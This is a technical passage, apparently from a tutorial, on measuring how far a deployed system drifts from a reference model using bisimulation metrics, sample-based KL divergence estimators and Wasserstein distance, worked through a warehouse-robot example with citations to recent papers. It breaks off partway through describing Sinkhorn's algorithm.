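The value of a state is the discounted total reward that an agent can expect from there. A working robot has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 5.26 in the reference and 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 3.57 in deployment. The gap is 1.69, and multiplying it by 1 − γ gives 0.169, the bisimulation distance. In general the distance is an upper limit:

(1 − γ) |V*(s) − Ṽ*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′),

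where V* and Ṽ* are the values under the best policy for each model. The proof shows that at every pass the current estimate of the values, multiplied by 1 − γ, is a 1-Lipschitz function with respect to the current distances. Its average therefore cannot change by more than the transport distance.

The scaled gap can be smaller than the bisimulation distance. Suppose that, in both models, somebody frees a stranded robot after one step. The working states now have values of 9.17 and 8.47, so the scaled gap is 0.070, but the bisimulation distance is 0.084. The metric adds up absolute differences in reward, so times when the deployed robot is ahead do not offset times when it is behind. The transition probabilities at the working state differ by the same amount as before, but the bisimulation distance has halved because the effects of that change do not last as long.

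This limit applies to the best policy in each model, which may not be the policy the robot follows. Because the distance takes a maximum over actions, a single action can determine it even if the robot never uses that action. For a fixed policy, an on-policy bisimulation metric averages rewards and transitions over the policy's actions before comparing them, and limits the gap in that policy's value. The lax bisimulation metric instead matches each action with the most similar action in the other model, so a mirror-image warehouse in which "left" and "right" have swapped places is at distance zero from the original.

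### From pairs of states to a single number

The metric gives one distance for each pair of states. *Measuring the Distance Between Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2016) proposes two ways to combine these into a single distance between two MDPs. The MDPs may have different states, but the states must be described in the same way, such as by position on a grid. The actions must correspond one to one, and the same goals must give the same reward.

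One of their measures is the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any state in either MDP to the nearest state in the other. The second gives each state equal weight and computes the transport distance between the two sets of states. They illustrate the difference with two four-cell mazes, one of which has an obstacle in place of an open cell. The cell that is open only in the other maze is at distance 20 from every state in the maze with the obstacle, so the Hausdorff distance is 20, even though the other cells have closer counterparts. The transport distance is 8.75.

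Song and colleagues then reused value estimates from solved 10 × 10 mazes to speed up learning in a new one. Learning was faster when the transport distance between the mazes was smaller, but it was unrelated to the Hausdorff distance. This supports using the transport distance to rank candidate models, but it does not provide a guarantee, because the limit on values requires the metric's weight on the future to be at least as large as the discount factor. The weight was 0.5 and the learners' discount factor was 0.9.

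Equal weights are also questionable for monitoring. For the stranded robot, the transport distance between the two sets of states is half of 0.169, or 0.085. If both models also contain eight identical states that the robot never enters, the distance falls to 0.017, even though the robot's work has not changed. One simple alternative is the bisimulation distance between the two starting states, which is 0.169 in either case. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) defines the distance between two MDPs this way.

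### Matching whole runs

The Cantor-Kantorovich metric compares trajectories instead, and does not use rewards. Banse, Renganathan and Jungers (2024), in *A Cantor-Kantorovich Metric Between Markov Decision Processes with Application to Transfer Learning*, fix a policy for each MDP and compute W1 between the resulting distributions of state sequences. The ground distance between two sequences is 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the first step at which they differ. For the stranded robot, the metric is 0.076, counting the start as step 0. If stranded robots earned as much as working ones, the metric would be the same, but the bisimulation distance would be zero.

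The metric is comparatively easy to approximate, because cutting the sequences off after N steps changes it by at most 2⁻ᴺ. It therefore gives little weight to late differences. A first difference at step 10 has a weight of about 0.001, whereas a discount factor of 0.9 would give that step a weight of 0.35. The metric also requires the states to match one to one, and it assigns the same distance whether two runs diverge by one cell or by fifty.

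Banse and colleagues had a learner start on a target grid with what it had learned on one of 100 other grids. On the target grid, a move went in the chosen direction half the time. Among source grids with less reliable moves, those at a smaller distance from the target gave the learner a better start. Source grids with more reliable moves always helped, because the policies learned there were also optimal on the target. Two sources at the same distance could therefore differ in how much they helped, depending on whether their moves were more or less reliable than the target's.

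Bisimulation metrics are also transport distances between runs. Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024) proved this for Markov chains, such as an MDP with a fixed policy, in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*. Like the adapted Wasserstein distance, their distance matches the two runs step by step. Each pair of states has a cost c(x, y), and the distance is the smallest expected discounted total cost. When the cost is (1 − γ)|r(x) − r(y)|, this distance satisfies the same equation as the bisimulation metric.

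The figure of 0.169 reflects how much less the deployed robot earns than the reference robot. Under the best matching, while both robots are working, each step has a probability of 0.8 that both continue, 0.1 that both get stranded, and 0.1 that only the deployed robot gets stranded. In the last case, the reference robot earns 1 more per step until it gets stranded too. The expected discounted total of these differences is 1.69, and multiplying it by 1 − γ gives 0.169.

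The result also makes it natural to compare processes of different sizes. Calo and colleagues compared a nine-cell grid with a larger four-room environment, where each room was a rotated copy of the small grid. The distances from the small grid's starting cell reflected the symmetry of the rooms.

The transport cost can also be the distance in cells between the two robots, instead of a difference in rewards. Suppose both robots are repeatedly told to move "forward" in a long aisle, endlessly. The robot on the original dusty floor falls another 0.2 cells behind with each command, and the discounted sum of the distances is 18 cells. This method needs no reward function, but someone still has to choose the ground metric.

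### Guarantees for pairs of MDPs

Researchers had used the bisimulation equation across two MDPs for years before anyone worked out which properties of a distance still hold. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) proved symmetry and a triangle inequality for any three MDPs that share a set of actions. An engineer can therefore add the distances from the simulator to last month's warehouse and from there to today's warehouse to get an upper limit on the total change. Tao and colleagues leave out the factor 1 − γ, so their distances are ten times as large when γ = 0.9, and the stranded robot's distance is 1.69.

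If the two models have the same states, a cheaper limit follows from total variation alone. Let R̄ be the largest difference in reward between any state of one model and any state of the other, for the same action. The distance between corresponding states is then at most

1/(1 − γ) × max { |R₁ − R₂| + γR̄/(1 − γ) × TV },

where the maximum is over state-action pairs. This requires no transport problems, but for the stranded robot it gives 9 instead of 1.69. It assumes that all the probability that moves ends up as far away as possible.

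Tao and colleagues also bound the loss from reusing a policy in a changed environment. A policy that is optimal in the reference falls short of the best policy in the new environment by at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest distance between matched states. For the stranded robot, this bound is 33.8, which is useless because no policy can earn more than 10 in total. The actual loss is zero, since the robot has only one action. In tests on random MDPs with 20 states, the bound always held, whereas Song and colleagues' figure was sometimes smaller than the actual loss.

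### The cost of computing the metric

Each pass solves one transport problem for every pair of states and every action. Two warehouses of 100 cells with four actions require 100 × 100 × 4 = 40,000 problems per pass, or about 1.8 million in total to reach an accuracy of 0.01 when γ = 0.9. Tao and colleagues point out that computing all the distances in a merged MDP would involve 200 × 200 pairs of states instead of 100 × 100. Each problem is small if each action can lead to only a few states. Ferns and colleagues put the worst-case running time for an MDP with |S| states and |A| actions at the order of |A| |S|⁴ log|S| per pass.

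They also give a shortcut that groups exactly bisimilar states and then applies total variation to the groups. It ran 100 to 10,000 times faster on a 5 × 5 grid. But when they used it to merge similar cells at a high discount factor, the result jumped from merging nothing to merging everything, so the shortcut offers little help with gradual changes.

Calo and colleagues replace the repeated passes with a single linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. For two 100-state chains, this program has 100 million variables, so they propose a faster approximation based on Sinkhorn's algorithm, which adds an entropy term to make transport problems easier to solve.

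Other recent methods treat the calculation as a game in which one player picks actions that expose differences in reward and the other picks the transport plan that keeps the total difference small. Pérez shows that the metric equals the value of a robust MDP (a model for planning against the worst case) whose states are pairs of the original states. Deciding whether a distance reaches a given threshold is therefore in NP, which means that one can check a proposed proof, here a choice of action for each pair, in polynomial time. For a fixed discount factor, the policy iteration algorithm computes the whole metric in polynomial time.

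Pérez tested this on Frozen Lake, a standard grid task in which an agent crosses ice with holes in it. On a map of 25 cells, the usual passes took 333 seconds and the faster version of policy iteration took 12. On a map of 100 cells, they took 5,298 and 314 seconds. On a map of 400 cells, the passes reached a two-hour limit and policy iteration ran out of memory. These times are for one implementation on a laptop processor, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of cells, so large enough maps would still be impractical on faster hardware.

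Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, found a similar advantage for a game-solving method on ten random MDPs with γ = 0.99. Their main result is a definition of the metric for γ = 1, without the factor 1 − γ, but the distance can then be infinite. The stranded robot's distance is 5, because a working robot earns 10 in total in the reference and 5 in deployment. If somebody always frees the robot after one step, it earns a long-run average of 0.91 per step in the reference and 0.83 in deployment, so the total difference grows forever and the distance is infinite.

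MICo, one of the lower-compute variants that Zurek and colleagues review, draws the two next states independently instead of searching for a transport plan. This makes each pass much faster but adds noise to the comparison. With the same weights as before, the reference robot's working state is 0.3146 from itself and 0.3153 from the deployed robot's working state, so a monitor using this distance would hardly detect the dust.

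All these methods take the transition probabilities as known. If they have to be estimated from logs, Tao and colleagues give a sample size that is enough for a chosen accuracy. Their formula requires about six million samples from each state-action pair to estimate the stranded robot's 1.69 to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. This is very conservative. A direct error calculation for this example suggests that about 30,000 observed steps of a working robot in each model would be enough, but such a calculation is rarely possible for a large warehouse.

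### When the extra work is worthwhile

If the two models have the same states and we only want to know how much reward a known policy loses, it takes much less computation to find the policy's value in each model and subtract. For two warehouses of 100 cells, this means solving two sets of 100 linear equations instead of more than a million transport problems. This method would have given the stranded robot's 1.69 directly.

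The bisimulation metric is worth computing when the two models' states do not correspond, for example after a change of map or sensor, or when the reference is a simplified simulator. It shows which states play similar roles in the two models, while a difference between two values does not. It also helps in setting one limit that covers the best policy in each model. In practice, the models must be small, or an engineer must first merge similar states.

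The reward function also has to include whatever the engineer cares about. If it has no penalty for entering the walkway, and driving there does not affect later rewards, a robot that enters the walkway is at distance zero from one that stays in its lane. The on-policy distance would also be zero if an intruder changed the robot's route without changing its rewards. The KL divergence between the trajectories being compared would be positive in both cases, so it makes sense to compute it as well when tampering is a concern.

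## Estimating KL divergence from samples

The KL figures so far come from known probabilities, but an engineer usually has only recorded samples. How to estimate the divergence depends on what else the engineer knows. If there are few possible outcomes, one can count how often each occurs. If one can compute the probability that each system gives to an outcome, as with two versions of a language model, one can average the log-ratio of those probabilities over the samples. With only two sets of samples, such as camera images, one also has to estimate the ratio, and it becomes very hard to establish that a divergence is large.

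### Counting outcomes

Suppose the robot receives 50 "forward" commands, of which 15 leave it where it is, 30 move it one cell and 5 make it overshoot. The plug-in estimate replaces the unknown deployed probabilities with these fractions:

estimate = Σ p̂(x) ln [p̂(x) / Q(x)].

Here p̂(x) is the fraction of moves that ended in x, and Q is the reference model. The fractions in this log happen to match the dusty floor's probabilities exactly, so the estimate is 0.157 nats.

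The plug-in estimate tends to be too high. On a clean floor the true divergence is zero, but 50 landings rarely split into exactly 5, 40 and 5, and every other split gives a positive estimate. The size of this bias follows from an approximation. Close to the reference, KL divergence is roughly half the sum of [p̂(x) − Q(x)]² / Q(x). The squared error in one fraction averages Q(x)[1 − Q(x)]/n for n independent moves, so each outcome adds about [1 − Q(x)]/2n. Over k outcomes this comes to

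bias ≈ (k − 1) / 2n,

or 0.02 nats for the robot.

The same approximation gives a threshold. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven, 2025) states that, for long logs, n times the divergence behaves like half a chi-squared variable with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The paper uses the opposite direction of KL, but the two directions agree when the fractions are close to the truth. A chi-squared variable with two degrees of freedom exceeds 5.99 in 5% of cases, so the estimate on a clean floor exceeds 5.99/100, or about 0.06 nats, in 5% of logs. An estimate of 0.05 is therefore unremarkable, whereas chance would produce 0.157 or more in only about 4 logs out of 10,000. This threshold is for a single check, and an alarm that checks the log continuously needs a different one.

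Subtracting 0.02 corrects the average, but on a clean floor the corrected estimate is negative in about 63% of logs. The bias also matters more when there are many estimates to choose from. If a warehouse has 400 state-action pairs, each with three outcomes and 50 visits, the largest of the 400 estimates averages about 0.13 nats even when nothing has changed, which is nearly as large as the divergence caused by the dust.

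### Missing outcomes and smoothing

If the reference is also a log, its sampling error adds a similar bias, so two logs of 50 moves give about 0.04 nats on a clean floor. An outcome missing from the reference log can also make the estimate infinite, which is a worse problem. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016) point out in *Estimation of KL Divergence* that this has a nonzero probability at any sample size, so the plug-in estimate has infinite bias.

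The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small invented count c to every outcome in the reference log:

q̂(x) = (N(x) + c) / (n + kc).

Additive smoothing estimates the probability of move x as (N(x) + c)/(n + ck), where N(x) is the number of times x occurred among n reference moves, k is the number of possible moves, and c is a positive constant. Setting c = 1 gives the Laplace estimator, and c = ½ gives the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator. Van der Hoeven and colleagues report that the KL divergence of the true distribution from its Laplace estimate averages at most (k − 1)/n, whatever the true distribution is. For large n, this is twice the smallest bound that any estimator can guarantee.

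But smoothing hides the difference between an outcome that is rare in the reference and one that never occurred. Suppose the robot lurches to cell 10 once in a hundred moves, but never in a reference log of 1,000 moves. If the possible landings are cells 0 to 10, Laplace smoothing gives a divergence of 0.021 nats and Krichevsky-Trofimov smoothing gives 0.024. Both are well below the dust's 0.157, and neither shows that the lurch was new.

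Smoothing can also produce a large estimate when the true divergence is zero. Suppose the engineer lists all 10,000 cells of a warehouse as possible outcomes of a move. Laplace smoothing then adds 10,000 invented moves to the 1,000 real ones, and the estimate for an unchanged robot is about 2.4 nats. It is better to list only the outcomes physically possible after one move, and to report separately how many deployed moves ended in a cell that does not appear in the reference log.

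The amount of smoothing should also depend on how much certainty the engineer wants. Van der Hoeven and colleagues cite a proof that, to keep the error low with probability 1 − δ, the best invented count is about the larger of 1 and ln(1/δ)/k. For a one-in-a-billion risk and three outcomes, that is about seven invented moves per outcome. Heavier smoothing protects better against an unlucky reference log but hides more. They also prove that, without smoothing, the error is of the ordinary size if every outcome has a probability of at least 32 ln(k/δ)/n. For the robot at 95% confidence, this requires about 1,300 reference moves, though the constant 32 is probably larger than necessary.

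No choice of c bounds the worst-case error. Bu and colleagues prove that no estimator can do so without further assumptions, even with two outcomes. Suppose a deployed robot turns left half the time, and a reference log of 1,000 moves contains only right turns. The divergence is 6.2 nats if the reference probability of a left turn is one in a million, and 13.1 nats if it is one in a trillion. With either probability, the log would almost certainly contain only right turns.

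Estimation becomes possible if we can assume that no outcome is more than f times as likely in deployment as in the reference. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) shows that, for large k, the deployed log must then be much longer than k/ln k and the reference log much longer than kf/ln k. The smoothed plug-in estimate requires somewhat longer logs, on the order of k for the deployed system and kf for the reference. In either case, it is better to collect a longer log from the reference than from the deployed system.

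### Three estimators for computable probabilities

With three possible landings and known probabilities, one can simply add up the terms of the KL formula. Nobody can do this for a language model, which can write more texts than anyone could list. But for any single text, it is easy to compute the probability that each of two models gives it. One can then draw samples x from the deployed model P and average one of three functions:

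- the log-ratio, ln [P(x)/Q(x)]
- half its square, ½ (ln [P(x)/Q(x)])²
- the corrected log-ratio, ln [P(x)/Q(x)] + Q(x)/P(x) − 1.

*Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compares three ways to estimate KL(P‖Q) from samples x drawn from P. The first is the log-ratio, ln(P(x)/Q(x)). Its average is the KL divergence by definition, but single values can be negative and vary widely. The second is half the square of the log-ratio. It is never negative, and its average is nearly right when P and Q are close, because it then has the same second-order approximation as KL divergence. The third adds r − 1 to the log-ratio, where r = Q(x)/P(x). This does not change the average, because r averages 1 under P. Since r − 1 tends to be low when the log-ratio is high, the two partly cancel. The sum is never negative because ln r ≤ r − 1 for every positive r.

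| Landing on the dusty floor | Probability | Log-ratio | Half its square | Corrected log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cell | 0.3 | 1.099 | 0.603 | 0.432 |
| 1 cell ahead | 0.6 | −0.288 | 0.041 | 0.046 |
| 2 cells ahead | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.157 | 0.206 | 0.157 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

Reducing the standard error to 0.02 nats takes about 970 moves with the log-ratio and about 80 with the corrected version. Half the squared log-ratio never reaches that accuracy, because it is 31% too high on average however many moves are recorded. In Schulman's test with two normal distributions whose true divergence is 0.005 nats, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for the log-ratio and 1.42 times for the corrected version, and half the squared log-ratio had a bias of 0.2%. At a true divergence of 0.5 nats, that bias rose to 25% and the correction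 helped much less. The standard deviation was 2 times the true value without it and 1.7 times with it.

The corrected version can fail badly when the deployed system has nearly stopped doing something that the reference does often, although Schulman calls it "strictly better" than half the square and it is better in his examples. Suppose the robot now lands 0, 1 or 2 cells ahead with probabilities 0.1, 0.899 and 0.001. The true divergence is 0.100 nats. The standard deviation is 0.15 for the log-ratio but 2.98 for the corrected version, which takes a value of 94 on a single overshoot. About 95% of logs with 50 moves contain no overshoot, and their estimates are around 0.006. If the robot has stopped overshooting altogether, the true divergence is 0.106, but the corrected version averages 0.006 however long the log is, because Q(x)/P(x) no longer averages 1.

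The samples must also come from the deployed system. On samples from any other source, the corrected version is still nonnegative but estimates neither direction of KL, according to the documentation of PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a function that computes it. For instance, on landings from the clean reference floor it averages 0.080, while KL(deployed‖reference) is 0.157 and KL(reference‖deployed) is 0.120.

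If only old samples are available, one can weight each by the ratio of its probability under the deployed system to its probability under the system that produced it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*, derive a corrected version for this case. For samples from the reference it is w ln w − w + 1, where w = P(x)/Q(x). On the clean floor this averages 0.157 again, with a standard deviation of 0.38. They also softly limit very large weights to keep the calculation stable, which can introduce bias. (Scoring two policies along the same reference runs needs no weights but averages over different states.)

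Some models do not provide the exact log-probabilities that these estimates need. Diffusion language models fill in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, and many different orders of filling lead to the same text. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces each log-probability with a noisy estimate of a lower bound, using the same random masks for both models so that some of the noise cancels. The difference between two lower bounds can be above or below the true log-ratio, so it should not be read as a KL divergence in nats.

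### Using the exact divergence at each step

For sequences, the chain rule gives a more reliable way to reduce noise. The log-ratio of a text is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. At each position, the models compute probabilities for every possible next token, but the log-ratio estimator uses only the probabilities of the token that was drawn. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) replace each token's log-ratio with the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, given the text so far. They sum these divergences over each text and average the sums over the sampled texts.

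Statisticians call this Rao-Blackwellisation, which means replacing a random quantity with its average given something already known. It leaves the expected value unchanged and never raises the variance. Each term is a KL divergence, so the total cannot be negative. The method adds little computation, since generating the text already requires one model's next-token distributions and scoring it requires the other's.

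In the robot example, Rao-Blackwellisation removes all the variance. Over 50 "forward" commands on the dusty floor, the log-ratio of a single run averages 7.85 nats with a standard deviation of 4.4, and about 3% of runs give a negative total. If the engineer knows both kernels, the Rao-Blackwellised estimate is exactly 50 × 0.157 = 7.85 nats in every run. This estimate varies only with the states or texts the system reaches, and here every step has the same divergence.

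Amini and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The reference was a version trained on film reviews, and the deployed model was a copy further trained to write positive ones. They took 512 review openings as prompts and drew 4,000 continuations of each. With one continuation per prompt, the log-ratio and the Rao-Blackwellised version both gave 6.76 nats, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.11 respectively. The Rao-Blackwellised version therefore needs roughly half as many texts for the same precision.

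The corrected log-ratio gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The standard deviation was large for the same reason as with the robot that had nearly stopped overshooting. The further-trained model rarely wrote negative reviews, but some of them had a high probability under the reference, so Q(x)/P(x) became enormous when one appeared. Tuning the weight of the correction reduced the standard deviation to 0.16, which was no better than for the plain log-ratio.

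They also used the method during training to seek a high reward with a small divergence from the reference. They trained 18 models with each estimator and looked for those that no other model beat on both reward and divergence. Of these, 76% came from the Rao-Blackwellised runs, rising to 95% among models with a divergence below 5 nats. The experiment covered only one task and one small model, but the variance guarantee holds in general.

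### A good estimate can give the wrong gradient

Training a policy to stay close to its reference requires the gradient of the divergence, not just its value. The gradient describes how the divergence changes when each of the policy's parameters is adjusted slightly. A common shortcut is to compute one of the estimates above and let software differentiate it. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that this usually gives the wrong gradient, even if the estimate itself is right on average.

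A change in the policy affects the divergence by changing the log-ratio of each sample and how often each sample occurs. The software treats samples as fixed once they are drawn, so it accounts only for the change in their log-ratios.

The faulty controller from earlier makes the consequences easy to calculate. It issues "forward" with probability 0.75, and the reference does so with probability 0.9. Raising 0.75 slightly should reduce KL(deployed‖reference) at a rate of 1.10 nats per unit of probability. Differentiating the three estimators on samples from the controller gives these average rates:

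| Estimator | Average rate of reduction | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 0 | Nothing |
| Half its square | 1.10 | KL(deployed‖reference) |
| Corrected log-ratio | 0.80 | KL(reference‖deployed) |

Half the squared log-ratio is a biased estimate of the KL divergence but gives the right gradient. The log-ratio itself is unbiased but contributes only noise to the gradient. The corrected log-ratio pulls the policy towards the reference by reducing the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped.

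In a test with 100 possible actions, differentiating the log-ratio made the divergence grow over time, and differentiating the corrected version reduced it more slowly than the right gradient did. The choice of gradient matters more when the models are further apart. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems while keeping it close to its starting point, the corrected version and the right gradient gave similar results. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion. The divergence was much larger, and the corrected version made little progress.

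Many programs also misapply the chain rule by computing a gradient for each token and adding them up, which leaves out each token's effect on later tokens. Tang and Munos found that including this effect reduced the divergence faster in the 70-to-8-billion experiment. Amini and colleagues also include it in their Rao-Blackwellised gradient.

### Samples alone

If we can't compute the probabilities and the outcomes are too varied to count, we also have to estimate the ratio P(x)/Q(x) from the samples. There are three common approaches.

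Nearest-neighbour estimators infer how dense each set of samples is from the distances between them. For every deployed sample xᵢ, one measures the distance ρᵢ to its nearest neighbour among the other n − 1 deployed samples, and the distance νᵢ to the nearest of the m reference samples. In d dimensions the estimate is

(d/n) Σ ln (νᵢ/ρᵢ) + ln [m/(n − 1)].

Suppose the two logs of the robot's stopping points are equally long. If a stopping point is 0.1 cm from the nearest other deployed point and 0.4 cm from the nearest reference point, the estimated deployed density there is about four times the reference density, so the point contributes ln 4 = 1.39 to the average. An estimate from one neighbour is very noisy, but the average over many samples can be accurate. Using the fifth or tenth neighbour instead reduces the noise but loses fine detail. Bu and colleagues note that such methods rely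 on smooth densities, so that a sample's neighbours are informative about it. The method can fail if the densities have sharp dips or if the log rounds positions so that many samples coincide.

Density-ratio estimators often use a classifier, as Laidlaw and colleagues did for occupancy measures. The classifier is trained on equal numbers of deployed and reference samples to tell them apart. If it gives sample x a probability c(x) of being deployed, the estimated ratio is c(x)/(1 − c(x)). On the dusty floor, three quarters of the moves that leave the robot in place come from the deployed log, which gives the correct ratio, 0.75/0.25 = 3. The KL estimate is the average logarithm of this ratio over deployed samples that the classifier has not seen, because a classifier that has memorised its training samples could produce a large estimate on them even if the two systems were identical.

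Variational estimators turn the problem into a search. For any bounded function f of the outcome,

KL(P‖Q) ≥ (average of f under P) − ln (average of e^f under Q).

This is the Donsker-Varadhan bound. One picks a family of functions, usually a neural network, estimates both averages from the samples, and adjusts f to maximize the right-hand side. In the dusty floor example, if f is 1 when the robot stays put and 0 otherwise, the bound is 0.3 − ln(0.9 + 0.1e) = 0.141 nats, close to the true 0.157. The best f is the log-ratio, which gives exactly 0.157.

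The average of e^f under Q is the weak point of the estimate, because a few rare samples with a high f can dominate it. *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation* (2021) gives a lower bound on the variance of this term, which for long logs is (e^KL − 1)/n. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 nats requires at least 17 reference samples for a single move on the dusty floor, and about 257,000 for 50 moves treated as one outcome (7.85 nats). Capping f in this term limits the variance but introduces a bias.

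### Why few samples cannot certify a large divergence

A better estimator would not remove this problem. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider methods that compute a lower bound on KL(P‖Q) from N samples of Q. They prove that if such a bound is valid with high probability for every P and Q, it will almost never exceed ln N, even if P is fully known.

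The proof compares Q with a mixture Q̃ that draws from Q with probability 1 − 1/N and from P with probability 1/N. Every outcome is at least 1/N times as likely under Q̃ as under P, so KL(P‖Q̃) is at most ln N. But N draws from Q̃ have at least a one-in-four chance of all coming from Q, in which case they look exactly like ordinary samples from Q. A method that often returns more than ln N on samples from Q would therefore return more than ln N too often on samples from Q̃, where that answer is wrong.

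If P is the deployed robot and Q is the reference, N is the length of the reference log. The largest divergence that can be certified from a thousand reference moves is 6.9 nats. The earlier example, with a 5-centimetre shift and a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, has a divergence of 12.5 nats, and certifying it without assumptions would take about 270,000 reference samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the limit for n samples from each distribution and also concludes that the sample size must grow exponentially with the divergence.

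This limit applies to estimates made without assumptions. If the engineer knows that both stopping points follow bell curves, a few dozen samples are enough to estimate the shift and the spread, and the formula then gives the divergence. For a trajectory, if the floor is equally dusty everywhere, the engineer can estimate the divergence per step, 0.157 nats, and use the chain rule to multiply it by the number of steps. The limit also does not apply if the reference probabilities are known. If a robot lands at cell 10 on all ten of its moves, and the reference model gives that landing a probability of one in a billion, the divergence is above 14 nats with 95% confidence.

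An estimate without a guarantee may also be good enough. McAllester and Stratos studied mutual information, the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. They suggest estimating it by fitting probability models to the data and subtracting one average log-loss from another. The result is neither an upper nor a lower bound, but in their synthetic experiments it was more accurate than the variational bounds when the mutual information was large.

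### Signs of a bad estimate

A negative estimate is always worth checking, though it is not always a mistake. On the dusty floor, the plain log-ratio is negative for 60% of single moves. If the average is still clearly negative after thousands of samples, the samples probably came from the wrong system, since the log-ratio averages −KL(reference‖deployed) on reference samples, or −0.120 nats here. The corrected version gives 0.080 in that situation, which hides the error, so it makes sense to compute the plain log-ratio as well, even when reporting another figure.

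It also helps to check how much of the total comes from the few largest values. For the robot that overshoots once in a thousand moves, one overshoot in a log of 50 adds 1.9 nats to the corrected estimate, when the true divergence is 0.1. If removing one or two samples changes the result this much, a standard error from the same samples is not reliable either. An estimate can also be wrong because the rare extreme values have not appeared yet. Comparing the plain and corrected averages sometimes reveals this. In the 95% of logs without an overshoot, the plain average is typically around 0.1 and the corrected average around 0.006.

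For counts, the simplest check is to repeat the calculation with c = 1, ½ and 0.01. On the dusty floor, with a reference log of 1,000 moves, the three results are almost identical. For the lurch, they are 0.021, 0.024 and 0.059 nats. The lurch estimate therefore mostly reflects the smoothing, and the number of lurches is more informative.

Estimates from samples can be tested against properties that the true divergence must have. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, found that existing variational estimators of mutual information failed such tests. Two independent copies of the data should give twice the value, and discarding part of each data point should never raise it. An engineer can apply the same tests to KL divergence by pairing up independent moves and by deleting a column from both logs. The engineer can also measure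 the estimator's error by splitting the reference log in half and comparing the halves, since the true divergence between them is zero.

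## Estimating Wasserstein distance from samples

Wasserstein distance is in one respect easier to estimate than KL divergence, because an outcome missing from the reference log does not make it infinite. An engineer can therefore weight the samples in each log equally and compute the distance between the two logs directly, without smoothing or a probability model. However, this plug-in estimate takes a lot of computation, and when each sample consists of many numbers, its error shrinks very slowly as the logs get longer.

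### Sorting the samples in one dimension

Suppose the cells are 50 centimetres long and the engineer measures how far the robot travels on each of five "forward" commands in each system. The reference robot travels 48, 51, 2, 50 and 99 centimetres, and the deployed robot travels 52, 3, 97, 1 and 49. To find W1, the engineer sorts both lists and pairs the values by rank.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
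|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (cm) | 2 | 48 | 50 | 51 | 99 |
| Deployed (cm) | 1 | 3 | 49 | 52 | 97 |
| Gap (cm) | 1 | 45 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The mean gap is 50/5 = 10 centimetres, or 0.2 cells. Pairing the moves in the order they were recorded would give 49.2 centimetres. Sorting gives the smallest mean because when a pairing matches the shorter of two reference moves with the longer of two deployed ones, swapping the partners never increases the total gap.

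*Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) gives the same rule for the general p-Wasserstein distance, with each gap raised to the power p. If the logs differ in length, the area between their cumulative curves still gives W1. Both calculations take little longer than sorting, so they are practical even for a log of a million moves.

Ten moves are weak evidence of a change, though. Even if the floor is clean in both systems, the estimated distance between two sets of five moves averages 0.26 cells, with each move counted in whole cells. The estimate can't be negative, so chance differences between the logs push its average above zero.

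### The linear program

If each sample has two or more coordinates, such as a position on the warehouse floor, there is no order to sort by, and one has to search for the best transport plan. Let the reference samples xᵢ have weights aᵢ and the deployed samples yⱼ have weights bⱼ. The plan γᵢⱼ is the amount of probability that moves from xᵢ to yⱼ, and W1 is the smallest value of

Σ γᵢⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ), subject to γᵢⱼ ≥ 0, Σⱼ γᵢⱼ = aᵢ and Σᵢ γᵢⱼ = bⱼ.

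Computing the distance between two logs of samples means solving a linear program. When the logs are of equal length, at least one optimal plan pairs their samples one to one, but there are too many pairings to try them all. Peyré and Cuturi point out that 70 samples per log already allow more than 10¹⁰⁰. Standard solvers avoid this search, but their worst-case time for n samples per log grows roughly as n³ log n, so ten times as many samples can take more than a thousand times as long. The program also becomes large, with 100 million unknowns for two logs of 10,000 samples each.

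Shortening one of the logs makes the program smaller. Li and Martínez (2020), in *High-Confidence Attack Detection via Wasserstein-Metric Computations*, compare a long record of normal behaviour with a short recent window, so that their attack detector can solve the program at every step.

### Sinkhorn's algorithm

For larger problems, most software solves a smoothed version. It minimises

Σ γᵢⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ) + ε KL(γ‖a⊗b),

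where a⊗b is the plan that draws the two outcomes independently. The second term is the entropic smoothing. It penalises plans that differ from independence, and the engineer sets its strength ε, which has the same unit as the ground metric. The best smoothed plan always has the form γᵢⱼ = uᵢKᵢⱼvⱼ, and the algorithm named after Richard Sinkhorn finds the factors u and v by correcting rows and columns in turn:

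1. Compute Kᵢⱼ = exp(−d(xᵢ, yⱼ)/ε) for every pair, and set every vⱼ to 1.
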